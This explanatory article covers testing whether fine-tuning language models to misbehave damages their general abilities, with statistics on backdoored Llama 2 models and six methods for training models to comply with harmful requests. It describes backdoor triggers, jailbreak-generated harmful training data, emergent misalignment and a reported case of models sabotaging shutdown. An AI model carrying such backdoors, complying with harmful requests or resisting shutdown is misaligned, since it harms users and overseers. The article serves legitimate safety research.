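# Testing whether fine-tuning a language model to misbehave damages its general abilities

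## What a before-and-after capability test measures

Misbehaviour fine-tuning means training a language model further on examples of bad conduct so that it adopts that conduct. Researchers do this to study the resulting misbehaviour, but the training can also make the model worse at arithmetic, recalling facts or following instructions. They check for this side effect with a capability regression test, in which they run the same ability tests on the original and fine-tuned models and see whether the fine-tuned model scores lower.

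Suppose an experimenter wants to train a chat model to give wrong medical advice. The experimenter starts with a model that answers health questions sensibly and collects several thousand such questions, each paired with a confident, harmful answer. For example, when a user describes crushing chest pain, the answer might recommend a nap. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make such answers more probable. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) collected training sets of this kind from earlier work, and the health sets contain from 6,000 to about 33,000 examples.

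A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice often misbehaves on unrelated prompts too. When training on one narrow kind of bad example has this effect, it is called emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a medical model of this type gave misaligned answers in 360 of 1,344 attempts (26.8%) on prompts outside its training domain. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong advice in several fields and found that the misconduct spread well beyond the advice. Fine-tuning on matching sets of good advice did not have this effect.

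A model organism, named by analogy with the laboratory fruit fly, is a model that researchers have deliberately given a known fault so that they can study it. Outsiders rarely know what went wrong in the training of a misbehaving commercial system, but an experimenter knows which training introduced a model organism's fault, and can vary the training data, look for the change inside the network and test remedies. Some researchers think the bad examples strengthen a villainous persona already latent in the model, while others attribute the misbehavior to the intent the examples imply or to properties of the training process. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open.

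### Why look for damage

If the medical model recommends a lethal dose of a common drug, it may have acquired a general tendency to give harmful answers, or it may have lost its knowledge of the right dose. Either cause can produce the same answer. In *Position*, a paper on the standards of evidence in research on human-like misbehaviour, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) point out that fine-tuning is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training wipes out old abilities. They count this among the rival explanations that studies of emergent misalignment too often fail to measure. They acknowledge that some studies check performance on standard tests, but say that few do so broadly.

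A capability test should help researchers avoid reading a motive into behaviour that has a simpler cause. Research on shutdown illustrates this mistake, although fine-tuning was not at issue there. One team reported that some models sabotage attempts to shut them down, which looks like self-preservation. A later investigation traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and to the models' incentive to complete the task.

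Domingues and colleagues' definition of emergent misalignment requires a real change in behaviour rather than a loss of capability. The two are easiest to confuse when graders compare an answer with a known fact. In tests for hallucination, for example, a judge model marks an answer as misaligned if it differs from the correct one, so an answer that is wrong only because the model has lost the knowledge is also marked as misaligned.

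A second reason to test capabilities is that safety researchers worry about systems that misbehave but still do their work well, and a damaged model organism may represent them poorly. If a model organism misbehaves and has also become worse at arithmetic, a method for detecting misbehaviour may work on it by picking up signs of the damage. The same method could then fail on a competent system, which shows no such signs. This failure is hypothetical, but it is a good reason to check the scores before relying on the model organism.

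A before-and-after capability test also helps show whether a модified model would still be useful to an attacker. Someone who strips out a model's safety training for private use needs the model to give competent help, and someone who publishes a model with a hidden fault needs other people to adopt it. A large fall in ability is therefore mildly good news for a defender, although it would spoil a scientist's experiment. If scores are unchanged, the attacker has given up little of the model's ability, and ordinary benchmark results will not warn anyone who downloads it.

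### The steps of the test

In outline the procedure is short.

1. Fix the starting model, meaning the exact model just before misbehaviour fine-tuning.
2. Choose ability tests on subjects that the fine-tuning data does not cover.
3. Hold the prompts, the chat template, the decoding settings and the scoring rule constant.
4. Run both models on the same questions.
5. Subtract the starting model's score from the fine-tuned model's score.

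The result is the capability change, in percentage points. A model that got 80% of the questions right before fine-tuning and 76% afterwards has a capability change of −4.

A test on the subject of the training mostly measures whether the training worked. When Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on bad answers to maths problems, the models' scores fell by an average of 22.6 points on a maths test. They fell by only 0.3 points on science questions and rose by 0.7 on an instruction-following test. The models had learned to do maths badly, as intended, but their other abilities seem to have been largely unaffected. Averaging the three changes would have misleadingly suggested a general decline of about seven points. The researchers therefore exclude from such comparisons any test whose subject appears in the training data.

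For the medical fine-tune, all three tests are kept, and scores changed by −4.4 points on science, +1.5 on maths and −0.2 on following instructions. The exclusion rule treats health and science as separate subjects, but school science includes questions about the human body, so some of the 4.4-point drop could come from the bad medical answers the model was trained to give. The design also cannot show whether the model has forgotten its medicine. Tests outside medicine do not measure this, and a medical test cannot easily distinguish forgetting from the wrong answers the model learned to give. A result with no drop therefore rules out broad damage to the extent that the tests are broad, but the model may still have lost knowledge of the subject on which it now misbehaves.

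Keeping conditions constant between the two runs takes care. The chat template is the fixed markup that separates the user's words from the model's, and changing it between runs can shift scores with no change in ability. Decoding is the procedure that picks each next token, or word fragment, from the model's probabilities. Its settings include the amount of randomness and the maximum length of an answer. Domingues and colleagues allow 320 tokens for a maths answer. The limit is rightly the same for both models, but a model that fine-tuning has made wordier may run out of room before it states the result, and so lose points even if its arithmetic is correct. Identical settings therefore let an experimenter attribute a difference to the training, but don't show what kind of difference it is, such as lost ability or longer answers. The settings also limit what the test covers. Four of the eight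 models have a mode for reasoning at length before answering, which the researchers switched off, so the scores apply only to the models without it.

A small difference between the before and after scores is partly luck in which questions the test includes. On a test of 200 questions, each question is worth half a percentage point. A coherence score, which is a judge model's 0 to 100 rating of whether an answer makes sense and fits the question, can't replace an ability test because a perfectly clear answer can be wrong. If researchers have trained a model to underperform on purpose, a low score reflects that training and is not evidence of damage.

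### Which starting model

Developers build a chat model in stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a model that continues whatever text it receives. Instruction tuning then turns this into a model that answers requests. Most misbehaviour fine-tuning of the kind described above starts from an instruction-tuned model, so Domingues and colleagues compare each fine-tuned model with that starting point.

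A comparison with the raw pretrained model would give a number with no useful meaning. Write R for the raw model's score, I for the instruction-tuned model's and F for the score after misbehaviour fine-tuning. Then

F − R = (F − I) + (I − R).

Comparing the misbehaving model with the raw model combines the effect of the misbehaviour fine-tuning with the effect of everything the developer did to make a chat model, and the second effect can easily be larger. Suppose a model scores 30 on a test of following instructions when raw, 75 after instruction tuning, and 65 after further training on bad medical advice. The bad advice lowered the score by 10 points, but a comparison with the raw model shows a gain of 35. Conversely, if instruction tuning lowered the score on a test of knowledge, a comparison with the raw model would wrongly attribute that loss to the bad advice.

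This mistake is easier to make because "base model" has two meanings. It can mean the raw pretrained model, but many papers, including the one by Domingues and colleagues, use it for whatever model the fine-tuning started from, even when that model is already instruction-tuned. The full name usually shows which kind of model it is, because developers tend to add "Instruct" or "it" to the names of instruction-tuned releases, as in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

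A fine-tuned model should be compared with the model it started from, which is not always the instruction-tuned release. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned "helpful-only" models, which have been trained to be useful but not to refuse harmful requests. Comparing the resulting models with the ordinary public release would mix the effect of the fine-tuning with the effect of different earlier training, so the right baseline is the helpful-only model. Similarly, a raw model trained directly on bad examples should be compared with the raw model before that training.

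### The usual tests

Five tests recur in this literature, and all five produce a score without anyone having to judge the quality of an answer.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law. ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, has multiple-choice questions from school science. The score on each test is the percentage of questions answered correctly. Domingues and colleagues treat the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, so the model does not have to write anything.

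GSM8K consists of school-level word problems that take several steps of arithmetic. The model writes out its working, and a program checks whether the final number matches the right answer. IFEval contains requests with conditions that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. The score is either the share of conditions the model meets or the share of requests for which it meets every condition. HumanEval has 164 short Python programming tasks. Each gives the opening of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model's code counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for that task.

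The mix of tests matters because a model can still answer multiple-choice questions correctly after losing some of its ability to write a response that does what was asked. Domingues and colleagues chose ARC-Challenge, GSM8K and IFEval partly for this reason. The misbehaviour they study appears in free-form answers, and a multiple-choice test alone would miss a decline in the skills those answers need.

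### Tests near their ceiling

Several of these tests have become too easy for the strongest models of 2026. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the leading models and those models are close to the highest result anyone has observed. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's standard error, a measure of how much the gap could vary by chance. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks to zero. A gap of half a standard error gives 0.78, and they treat 0.7 and above as high.

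Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 reached that level. The sample included MMLU, GSM8K, IFEval and HumanEval, and the researchers name HumanEval as a widely used test on which the top systems now score almost the same. The 29 may include tests that still leave plenty of room for higher scores, because the index can also be high when the leading models cluster at a low score.

A model that scores near a test's ceiling can lose ability with little change in its score, because its ability is far above what the questions require. A standard formula from educational testing gives the probability of a correct answer as 1/(1 + e^−(a − d)), where a is the test-taker's ability and d is the question's difficulty. Suppose fine-tuning reduces a model's ability by half a unit. On questions that match the model's original ability, its expected score falls from 50% to about 38%. On questions four units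 easier, the same loss lowers the score from 98.2% to 97.1%, a difference of roughly two questions in 200, which chance alone could produce.

Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, a category that includes mislabelled answers, in 40 of their 60 benchmarks. A one-point difference near the top of a saturated test may therefore also partly reflect agreement with a faulty answer key.

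How much saturation matters depends on the starting model. The saturation index describes the leading systems, while the eight models that Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned have between 4 and 70 billion parameters. A test that is trivial for the best model may still be hard for a small one. Large losses show up even on an easy test, but interpreting a small change requires the starting model's own score. With enough questions, a drop of 0.2 points from 60% is decent evidence that little happened. If the same drop is from 98%, there could still be a real decline that the questions were too easy to reveal.

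## Backdoored Llama 2 models: how large a drop must be to count

Llama 2, the family of chat models that Meta released in 2023, scored near the middle of the MMLU scale, so its scores would have had plenty of room to fall if fine-tuning had damaged its abilities. In *Stealthy and Persistent Unalignment on Large Language Models via Backdoor Injections* (December 2023), Cao, Cao and Chen fine-tuned two of these models and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to give harmful answers only when a prompt contained a secret trigger, a kind of hidden fault called a backdoor. They also checked whether the backdoored models stayed useful.

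For the Llama models, the check included 30 randomly chosen MMLU questions from each of the 57 subjects, or 1,710 in all. Accuracy fell from 46.31% to 44.32% for the 7-billion-parameter model, Llama-2-7b-chat, and from 52.51% to 50.53% for the 13-billion-parameter model. Each model answered about 34 fewer questions correctly. Cao and colleagues concluded that the models had kept their general ability, but gave no error bars.

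The researchers also tested all three models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn, open-ended questions, with GPT-4 grading the answers from 1 to 10. They then tried to remove the backdoor by re-alignment, which meant further fine-tuning on refusals of harmful requests. For the Llama models, they mixed in ordinary conversations. Higher levels of re-alignment meant more passes through this data.

| Test and model | Starting model | Backdoored | Re-aligned, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
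|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama 2 7b (%) | 46.31 | 44.32 | 43.39 | 42.16 | 41.46 |
| MMLU, Llama 2 13b (%) | 52.51 | 50.53 | 49.18 | 48.36 | 47.89 |
| MT-Bench, Llama 2 7b | 6.27 | 5.68 | 5.67 | 5.54 | 5.36 |
| MT-Bench, Llama 2 13b | 6.65 | 6.05 | 5.48 | 5.14 | 4.98 |
| MT-Bench, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8.43 | 7.98 | 7.99 | 7.64 | 7.69 |

Cao and colleagues describe the backdoored 7b model as preserving 91% of the original's performance on MT-Bench and 96% on MMLU. The MMLU ratio overstates how much ability the model kept, because guessing among four options scores 25%. The model's margin over guessing fell from 21.3 points to 19.3, so it kept about 91% of that margin.

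The drops after re-alignment are larger, but they are poor evidence about misbehaviour fine-tuning, because re-alignment trained the backdoored models to refuse. By level 3, the 13b model had lost a quarter of its original MT-Bench score, and more than half of that loss came after the backdoor was in place.

### The standard error of a two-point drop

The standard error here measures how much a score would typically vary from one draw of 30 questions per subject to another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the calculations for language models, after observing that the field mostly reported the highest number without testing whether the difference was more than noise. For a share p of correct answers on n questions, the standard error is

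SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

This gives about 1.2 percentage points for each of the 7b model's two MMLU scores. If the scores come from separate sets of questions, the standard error of their difference is

√(SE₁² + SE₂²) = √(1.21² + 1.20²) ≈ 1.70 points.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed change. For a drop of 1.99 points, it runs from a loss of 5.3 points to a gain of 1.3. The interval for the 13b model is almost identical. On this calculation, the data are compatible with no damage and also with a loss two and a half times the one observed.

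The drop is clearer over the full sequence of training. After level 3 re-alignment, the 7b model scored 4.85 points lower than it did at the start, with an interval from about −8.2 to −1.5. Even by this cautious method, the two rounds of fine-tuning together lowered its ability.

There are weaker hints that the backdoor training contributed to the drop. Both Llama models fell by the same amount, and the 7b model scored 45.32, 44.33 and 44.32 after one, two and three passes through the backdoor data. However, all three scores are compared with the same starting score of 46.31, so if that score was high by chance, they would all look like declines.

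### Comparing the models question by question

The calculation above discards information if both models answered the same questions. Questions that are hard for the starting model are usually hard for its fine-tuned version too, so an unlucky draw of hard questions lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference between them. Miller therefore recommends a paired analysis, which uses the difference between the two models' scores on each question.

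For questions marked right or wrong, only those whose result changed contribute to the difference. Let d be the share of questions that changed in either direction, and Δ the net change in the score, both as fractions. The paired standard error is

SE = √((d − Δ²)/n).

Suppose the 7b model's answers switched between right and wrong on 10% of the 1,710 questions. It could have lost 102 questions that it used to get right and gained 68 that it used to get wrong, for a net loss of 34. The standard error is then about 0.76 points and the 95% interval runs from −3.5 to −0.5, so the same two-point drop is now distinguishable from zero.

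Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, reach the same kind of verdict with McNemar's test. If training did no net harm, a question whose result changed is as likely to have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The chance that 102 or more of 170 changes would go from right to wrong is then about 0.6%. Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2 when accuracy is near 50% and a tenth of the questions change.

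This may not be enough to draw a firm conclusion from the 2023 figures, because Cao and colleagues don't state that both models were tested on the same 1,710 questions. They also don't report the share of questions whose results changed, so the ten per cent figure is an assumption.

Research on compressed models, which store their weights at lower precision to save memory, suggests a plausible range for the share of changed questions. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. In the MMLU comparisons, the median share of changed questions was 14.0%, and the middle half lay between 9.3% and 25.9%. Fine-tuning could change more or fewer answers than compression does, so these figures are only a rough guide to the Llama case.

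| Share of questions that changed | Standard error (points) | 95% interval for the 7b model's capability change |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.54 | −3.0 to −0.9 |
| 10% | 0.76 | −3.5 to −0.5 |
| 14.0% | 0.90 | −3.8 to −0.2 |
| 25.9% | 1.23 | −4.4 to +0.4 |
| 49.5% | 1.70 | −5.3 to +1.3 |

The drop is distinguishable from zero if the result changed on fewer than about 17.7% of the questions. The bottom row reproduces the unpaired result, which assumes that a model and its fine-tuned version agree no more often than two unrelated models with the same scores would. That is hard to believe, so if both models answered the same questions, a small real loss is more likely than no loss. A file listing each model's result on each question would settle this.

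Some changes in a model's results have nothing to do with training. When Kübler and colleagues ran an unmodified Llama 3.1 model twice with identical settings, 1.3% of its results changed, and moving it to other hardware or serving software changed 2.4% to 2.8%. Rounding in the arithmetic causes these changes, because it can alter which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. The changes tend to cancel in the average, but they widen the interval. Deliberate randomness in decoding has the same effect. Miller recommends averaging several answers to each question or, where possible, scoring the probability that the model assigns to the right answer.

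### What the standard error leaves out

The calculation so far treats the questions as a sample from a larger pool. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a test's fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly in one and not in the other. Llama-2-7b-chat got about 34 fewer of its sampled questions right after fine-tuning, and that count needs no error bar, except for any randomness in the answers. The error bar matters because Cao and colleagues wanted to make a claim about general ability.

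The standard error needs adjusting when test questions come in groups. If a reading test has many questions about each passage, a model that misunderstands one passage may lose several points at once, so the test provides less independent information than the same number of unrelated questions would. Miller found that adjusting for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. This is less of a problem for the MMLU sample, because it took the same number of questions from every subject. Underestimated standard errors may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

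None of these formulas accounts for variation between training runs that differ only in random seed. So an interval that excludes zero shows that this particular fine-tuned model is worse, but not that the training recipe makes models worse.

The MT-Bench results are harder to judge because answers are graded on a ten-point scale, not as right or wrong, and the paper gives only averages. The 7b model's drop of 0.59 would be distinguishable from zero if the changes on individual questions had a standard deviation below about 2.7 points. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which fell by 0.45, the standard deviation would have to be below about 2.1. All three models fell, which makes chance a less plausible explanation, but GPT-4 graded every answer, so a bias in its grading, such as favoring longer replies, could affect all three results.

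### Why "no significant drop" is not "no drop"

The unpaired interval for the 7b model includes both zero and a five-point loss. If it were the only interval available, a paper could truthfully report that the model's score did not fall significantly, and readers might mistake this for evidence that the ability survived. A smaller test would make a non-significant result even more likely. With 100 questions and an unpaired analysis, even a fall from 46% to 33% would not be significant at the usual 5% level.

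Large tests have the opposite problem. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, used more than 11,000 paired trials and notes that at that size even an effect far too small to matter will appear significant. A significance test checks for evidence that the change is not exactly zero, and fine-tuning will rarely leave an ability exactly unchanged. For a model organism, it is more useful to know whether the loss is small enough to ignore.

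An equivalence test addresses this by requiring evidence that any change is small. The experimenter chooses a margin m, the largest change that would not matter for the purpose at hand, and starts from the hypothesis that the true change is at least that large. The experimenter then runs one test to rule out a loss of m or more and another to rule out a gain of m or more. If both are ruled out, the experimenter can claim equivalence within ±m. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −m and m. A researcher who worries only about damage can drop the test for gains.

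Assuming that the 7b model's results changed on 10% of the questions, the 90% interval for the change in its MMLU accuracy runs from −3.2 to −0.7 points. This fits within a margin of five points but not three. Even the unpaired interval, from −4.8 to +0.8, just fits within five. If Cao and colleagues had announced a five-point margin beforehand, their data would have supported the claim that MMLU accuracy stayed within it.

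A drop can therefore be both real and within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) tested models on puzzles in English and Korean. In four models, scores in the two languages differed by up to 4.8 points, and a paired test could distinguish each difference from zero. All four still passed an equivalence test with a margin of ten points.

### Choosing the margin

Allowing a five-point drop is generous for a model that scores 46%, because five points is nearly a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing. Domingues and colleagues use the same threshold to flag fine-tuned models. The right threshold depends on what the model is for, so statistics can't determine it. A three-point drop on MMLU may matter to a scientist who wants to study a realistic model, but may not matter to an attacker.

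Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose checking every model organism against its starting model on MMLU and MT-Bench, the two tests the 2023 paper used. They re-examined 19 published organisms with harmless planted quirks and tried to uncover each quirk with the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. The tool did better on organisms with higher MMLU scores (a correlation of 0.76). The organisms also differed in their training recipes, so this doesn't show that lost ability hid the quirks, but the correlation is still a reason for anyone who tests such tools to choose a narrow margin.

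The experimenter has to fix the margin before seeing the results. Some margin will accommodate any finite drop, and a researcher who has just observed a loss of two points can easily decide that three would have been acceptable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derives its equivalence margins from the data, so it rightly presents them as bounds on the size of the effect and does not claim equivalence. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* also reports the tightest margin that its data support, to remove the researchers' discretion. For the Llama model, such a bound would be "a loss of no more than 3.2 points, if a tenth of the questions changed". That is informative, but readers must still decide whether 3.2 points is negligible.

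Papers on model compression almost never set a margin before testing. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as its original, and none had declared a numerical margin. In his older set of comparisons, mostly community-made compressions of models from 2023, only 4.9% could be certified as equivalent within two points. In 69% of these comparisons, the test was too small to establish either equivalence or a difference.

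### How many questions a test needs

The number of questions follows from the margin and from the share d that changes. For an equivalence test with an 80% chance of success when the true change is zero, Singh uses

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d/m².

At the median rate for MMLU in his data, d = 0.14, a margin of two points requires 2,164 questions. A three-point margin requires 962, and halving the margin to one point quadruples the number to 8,656. These figures are minimums because they assume that fine-tuning causes no loss. If it has really lowered the model's score by one point, only one point of a two-point margin is left, so the test needs roughly as many questions as a one-point margin would with no loss.

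Detecting a drop of a given size takes slightly more questions than showing equivalence within a margin of that size. By Miller's formula, an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point drop requires about 1,960 paired questions if 10% of the answers change between right and wrong, or about 9,700 questions if the analyst ignores the pairing. Even on favourable assumptions, the sample of 1,710 was a little small for detecting the drop that Cao and colleagues observed. The whole MMLU test has about 14,000 questions.

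Larger tests can detect much smaller drops. On a suite of about 20,000 questions, Kübler and colleagues detected a drop of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model after compressing part of its working memory. Only 4.2% of its results had changed, which kept the standard error to 0.14 points. They released a script that runs the paired tests on the output of a widely used evaluation program, and *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and grouped comparisons. Both tools need the result for each question, so an experimenter has to save those results when running the models.

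## Six fine-tuning methods compared: lost knowledge or failure to follow the answer format

When a model's test score drops by more than chance would explain, the cause can still be unclear. The model may have lost the knowledge needed to answer, or it may still have that knowledge but write its answers in a form that the scoring program can't read. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, which compares six ways of fine-tuning chat models to comply with harmful requests.

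The researchers used four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral, GLM-4 and Gemma 2. Their training set has 390 unsafe questions, 30 in each of 13 categories such as fraud and malware. Each question comes with a refusal and a harmful answer. They got the harmful answers from ChatGPT with jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safety training. The first four methods below train the model to imitate the harmful answers, and the last two also use the refusals.

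- LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains pairs of small matrices whose product adjusts them.
- QLoRA does the same on a copy of the model compressed to 4 bits per weight, which saves memory.
- AdaLoRA is a version of LoRA that gives more trainable numbers to the parts of the network where they help most.
- IA3 trains only a few vectors that scale signals inside the network up or down, so it changes far fewer numbers than LoRA.
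- DPO (direct preference optimization) makes the harmful answer more probable relative to the refusal, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) combines imitation of the harmful answer with a penalty for favouring the refusal, and needs no frozen copy.

Zhang and colleagues measured ability by averaging scores on MMLU, GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a short passage) and PIQA (questions about which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task would work). They measured misconduct by asking each model 1,900 unsafe questions and having three judge models vote on whether each reply was unsafe. The table shows averages over the four models.

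| Method | Ability score | Capability change | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 74.66 | – | 29% |
| LoRA | 68.50 | −6.16 | 59% |
| QLoRA | 69.87 | −4.79 | 55% |
| AdaLoRA | 73.95 | −0.71 | 50% |
| IA3 | 74.35 | −0.31 | 36% |
| DPO | 75.69 | +1.03 | 42% |
| ORPO | 73.61 | −1.05 | 75% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that this training has no significant impact on general ability. That is a fair summary of four of the methods, whose averages moved by about a point or less, but not of LoRA, which lowered the average by 6.16 points and took Llama 3.1 from 76.40 to 67.71. They note that LoRA and QLoRA did worse than the rest, but attribute this to a slight weakening of the models' ability to follow instructions.

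### Which tests carry the losses

The scores on each test show how far that explanation reaches. These are the capability changes under LoRA:

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | BoolQ | PIQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −4.71 | −6.25 | −19.08 | −4.74 | −8.69 |
| Mistral | −6.86 | −1.56 | +4.35 | −12.73 | −4.20 |
| GLM-4 | −4.38 | −9.37 | −4.95 | −16.27 | −8.74 |
| Gemma 2 | −1.50 | −4.68 | −4.68 | −1.25 | −3.03 |
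| All four | −4.36 | −5.47 | −6.09 | −8.75 | −6.16 |

In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues attribute the LoRA and QLoRA declines mainly to Llama 3.1's results on GSM8K and BoolQ. The system prompt, an instruction placed before each question, specified an answer format, but after fine-tuning Llama often did not follow it. Under LoRA, 21.62% of its BoolQ replies were not in the required format. The researchers report not seeing this problem in the other three models.

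For Llama's BoolQ score, the explanation works very well. Let f be the share of replies in the wrong format and a the accuracy of the remaining replies. If the program marks every misformatted reply wrong, then

score = (1 − f) × a.

With f = 0.2162 and a score of 66.12%, a comes to 84.4%. The starting model scored 85.20%, so Llama did about as well as before on the replies that the program could read. Nearly all of the 19-point drop could therefore be due to formatting errors. This doesn't prove that Llama's reading ability was undamaged, because the misformatted replies may have been to unusually hard or easy questions.

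The format explanation does not account for most of the overall decline, because Llama's losses on BoolQ and GSM8K together make up only about 1.6 of LoRA's 6.16 points. GLM-4 fell as far as Llama did, and the largest average loss is on PIQA, which the explanation does not cover. Guessing between PIQA's two options scores about 50%. GLM-4 dropped from 84.33% to 68.06%, losing nearly half of its margin over guessing, and Mistral lost slightly more than half. If these two models did keep to the format, something else lowered their scores, perhaps a loss of practical knowledge or a new habit such as favouring the first option. Mistral's BoolQ score rose by 4.35 points under the same training, so not all of its abilities declined.

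MMLU scores fell in all four models. If the researchers ran the whole test, the losses of four to seven points in three of the models are very unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the loss could still come from misformatted answers, and Zhang and colleagues report a format-failure rate only for Llama on BoolQ.

The GSM8K results deserve much less weight because they probably come from only 64 questions. The full test has 1,319, according to the documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit. Zhang and colleagues used a different toolkit, OpenCompass, whose *Quick Start* guide uses a 64-question demonstration version of GSM8K. They don't mention using this version, but all 28 reported scores, before and after fine-tuning, are multiples of 1/64, to within rounding. If they did use it, each question was worth 1.56 points, and Llama's loss of 6.25 points was four questions. LoRA's overall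 decline doesn't depend on this test, since the average drop on the other three is 6.4 points.

### A correct answer in the wrong format

Suppose a passage says that a lighthouse got an automatic lamp in 1983 and that the last keeper left that year. The question is whether a keeper still lives there. The prompt's instructions are to write "ANSWER:" followed by A for yes or B for no, and the scoring program searches for exactly that.

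| Reply | Strict program | Reader who looks for the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ANSWER: B | Correct | Correct |
| No, the last keeper left in 1983. | Wrong | Correct |
| ANSWER: A | Wrong | Wrong |

The model that wrote the second reply understood the passage but gets the same mark as the model that misread it. If fine-tuning moves a fifth of a model's replies from the first row to the second, the model's score falls by 20 points with no loss of understanding. Real scoring programs can be just as strict. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024) describes a script that reads only the text after "Final Answer:" and, for GSM8K, checks the number there.

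A looser parser (the code that finds the answer in a reply) can recover some of these points. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) used a second language model to extract a final answer from each failed reply by Google's Gemma 4. Gemma's starting score was 67.7% under the strict rule and about 91% with the extractor. A technique for improving the prompt added 6.1 points under the strict rule but only 1.5 with the extractor, so most of the apparent improvement came from better formatting.

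A capable extractor might also work out the answer itself and credit it to the model under test. The instructions in that experiment sensibly told the extractor to return nothing if it couldn't identify an answer. A researcher should also run the extractor on the starting model's failures, because otherwise only the fine-tuned model has its failures rechecked.

Domingues and colleagues score ARC-Challenge by option likelihood, which needs no parser because the model writes nothing. In the lighthouse example, the model might give A a probability of 0.02 and B a probability of 0.10, with most of the rest on the word "No". A written reply would have begun with "No" and broken the format, but the model still gets the point because B has a higher probability than A.

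Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, used a closely related method. They fine-tuned chat models on 100 harmful examples and then scored MMLU, PIQA and BoolQ by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. They also used the OpenCompass toolkit. Two studies can therefore use the same benchmark and toolkit but differ in whether a badly formatted answer lowers the score.

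The most useful check is to score one benchmark both by the answers the model writes and by the likelihood it assigns to each option. If only the written-answer score falls, the model probably still has the knowledge, but if both scores fall, format can't be the whole explanation. BoolQ and PIQA have only two possible answers per question, so using them to find out what happened to GLM-4 and Mistral would take little compute.

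Ordinary fine-tuning can produce a large gap between scores on written answers and scores based on option likelihood. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) fine-tuned three chat models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters on harmless technical and biomedical facts. Scores on four tests that require a written answer fell by an average of 35 points. The average MMLU score, measured by option likelihood, fell by 0.4 points. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the share of replies from which the program could not extract an answer rose from 6% to 45%.

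The models in that study had learned to write briefly from their training examples, and the median length of their maths solutions fell from 242 words to 42. Skipping the working can lead to wrong answers as well as badly presented ones, so formatting may not account for all of the 35 points. MMLU also tests different things from the other four benchmarks. The gap is strong evidence that the damage was mainly to written answers, but for these two reasons it doesn't measure the effect of the scoring method alone.

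There is also a reasonable case for counting format failures as wrong answers. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) improved its parser for Korean answers and rescored every reply, but still marked the unreadable ones wrong, on the grounds that keeping to a format is partly a test of following instructions. A manual check of 160 of these replies found no valid final answers. Some repeated the answer choices and others gave irrelevant explanations. A model that does this is less capable in a way its users would notice, even if it hasn't forgotten any facts. The simplest solution is to report the share of format failures beside the score, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) does for each experiment, so that readers can decide how much these failures matter for their purpose.

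### Damage compared with misconduct

A method can preserve ability simply by changing the model very little. IA3 lowered scores by only 0.31 points, but it raised the share of unsafe replies only from 29% to 36%, so it is weak evidence of how much ability a thoroughly misbehaving model would lose. Shi and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights lowered scores on their five tests by 28.1 points on average, compared with 13.7 for LoRA, but the LoRA models also learned only about a third as much of the new material.

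However, Llama 3.1 could be made to misbehave without losing general ability. With LoRA, its unsafe replies rose from 35% to 74% and its average ability score fell by 8.69 points. AdaLoRA and ORPO each raised unsafe replies to 76%, but the average score also rose, by 1.05 and 0.72 points respectively. Gemma 2 lost 3.03 points with LoRA, although its unsafe replies rose only from 2% to 9%. In these experiments, the loss of ability depended more on the fine-tuning method than on how badly the model ended up behaving.

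It is harder to tell which part of the training recipe matters. ORPO and DPO also trained LoRA matrices of the same size, but Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00003 for them and 0.0002 for the four methods that only imitate examples. The learning rate sets the size of each training update. ORPO may have preserved the models' abilities because of its objective, or because its learning rate was nearly seven times lower. AdaLoRA used the same rate as LoRA and did far less damage, which is evidence that the higher rate alone doesn't cause the damage. Running plain LoRA at the lower rate would help settle the question.

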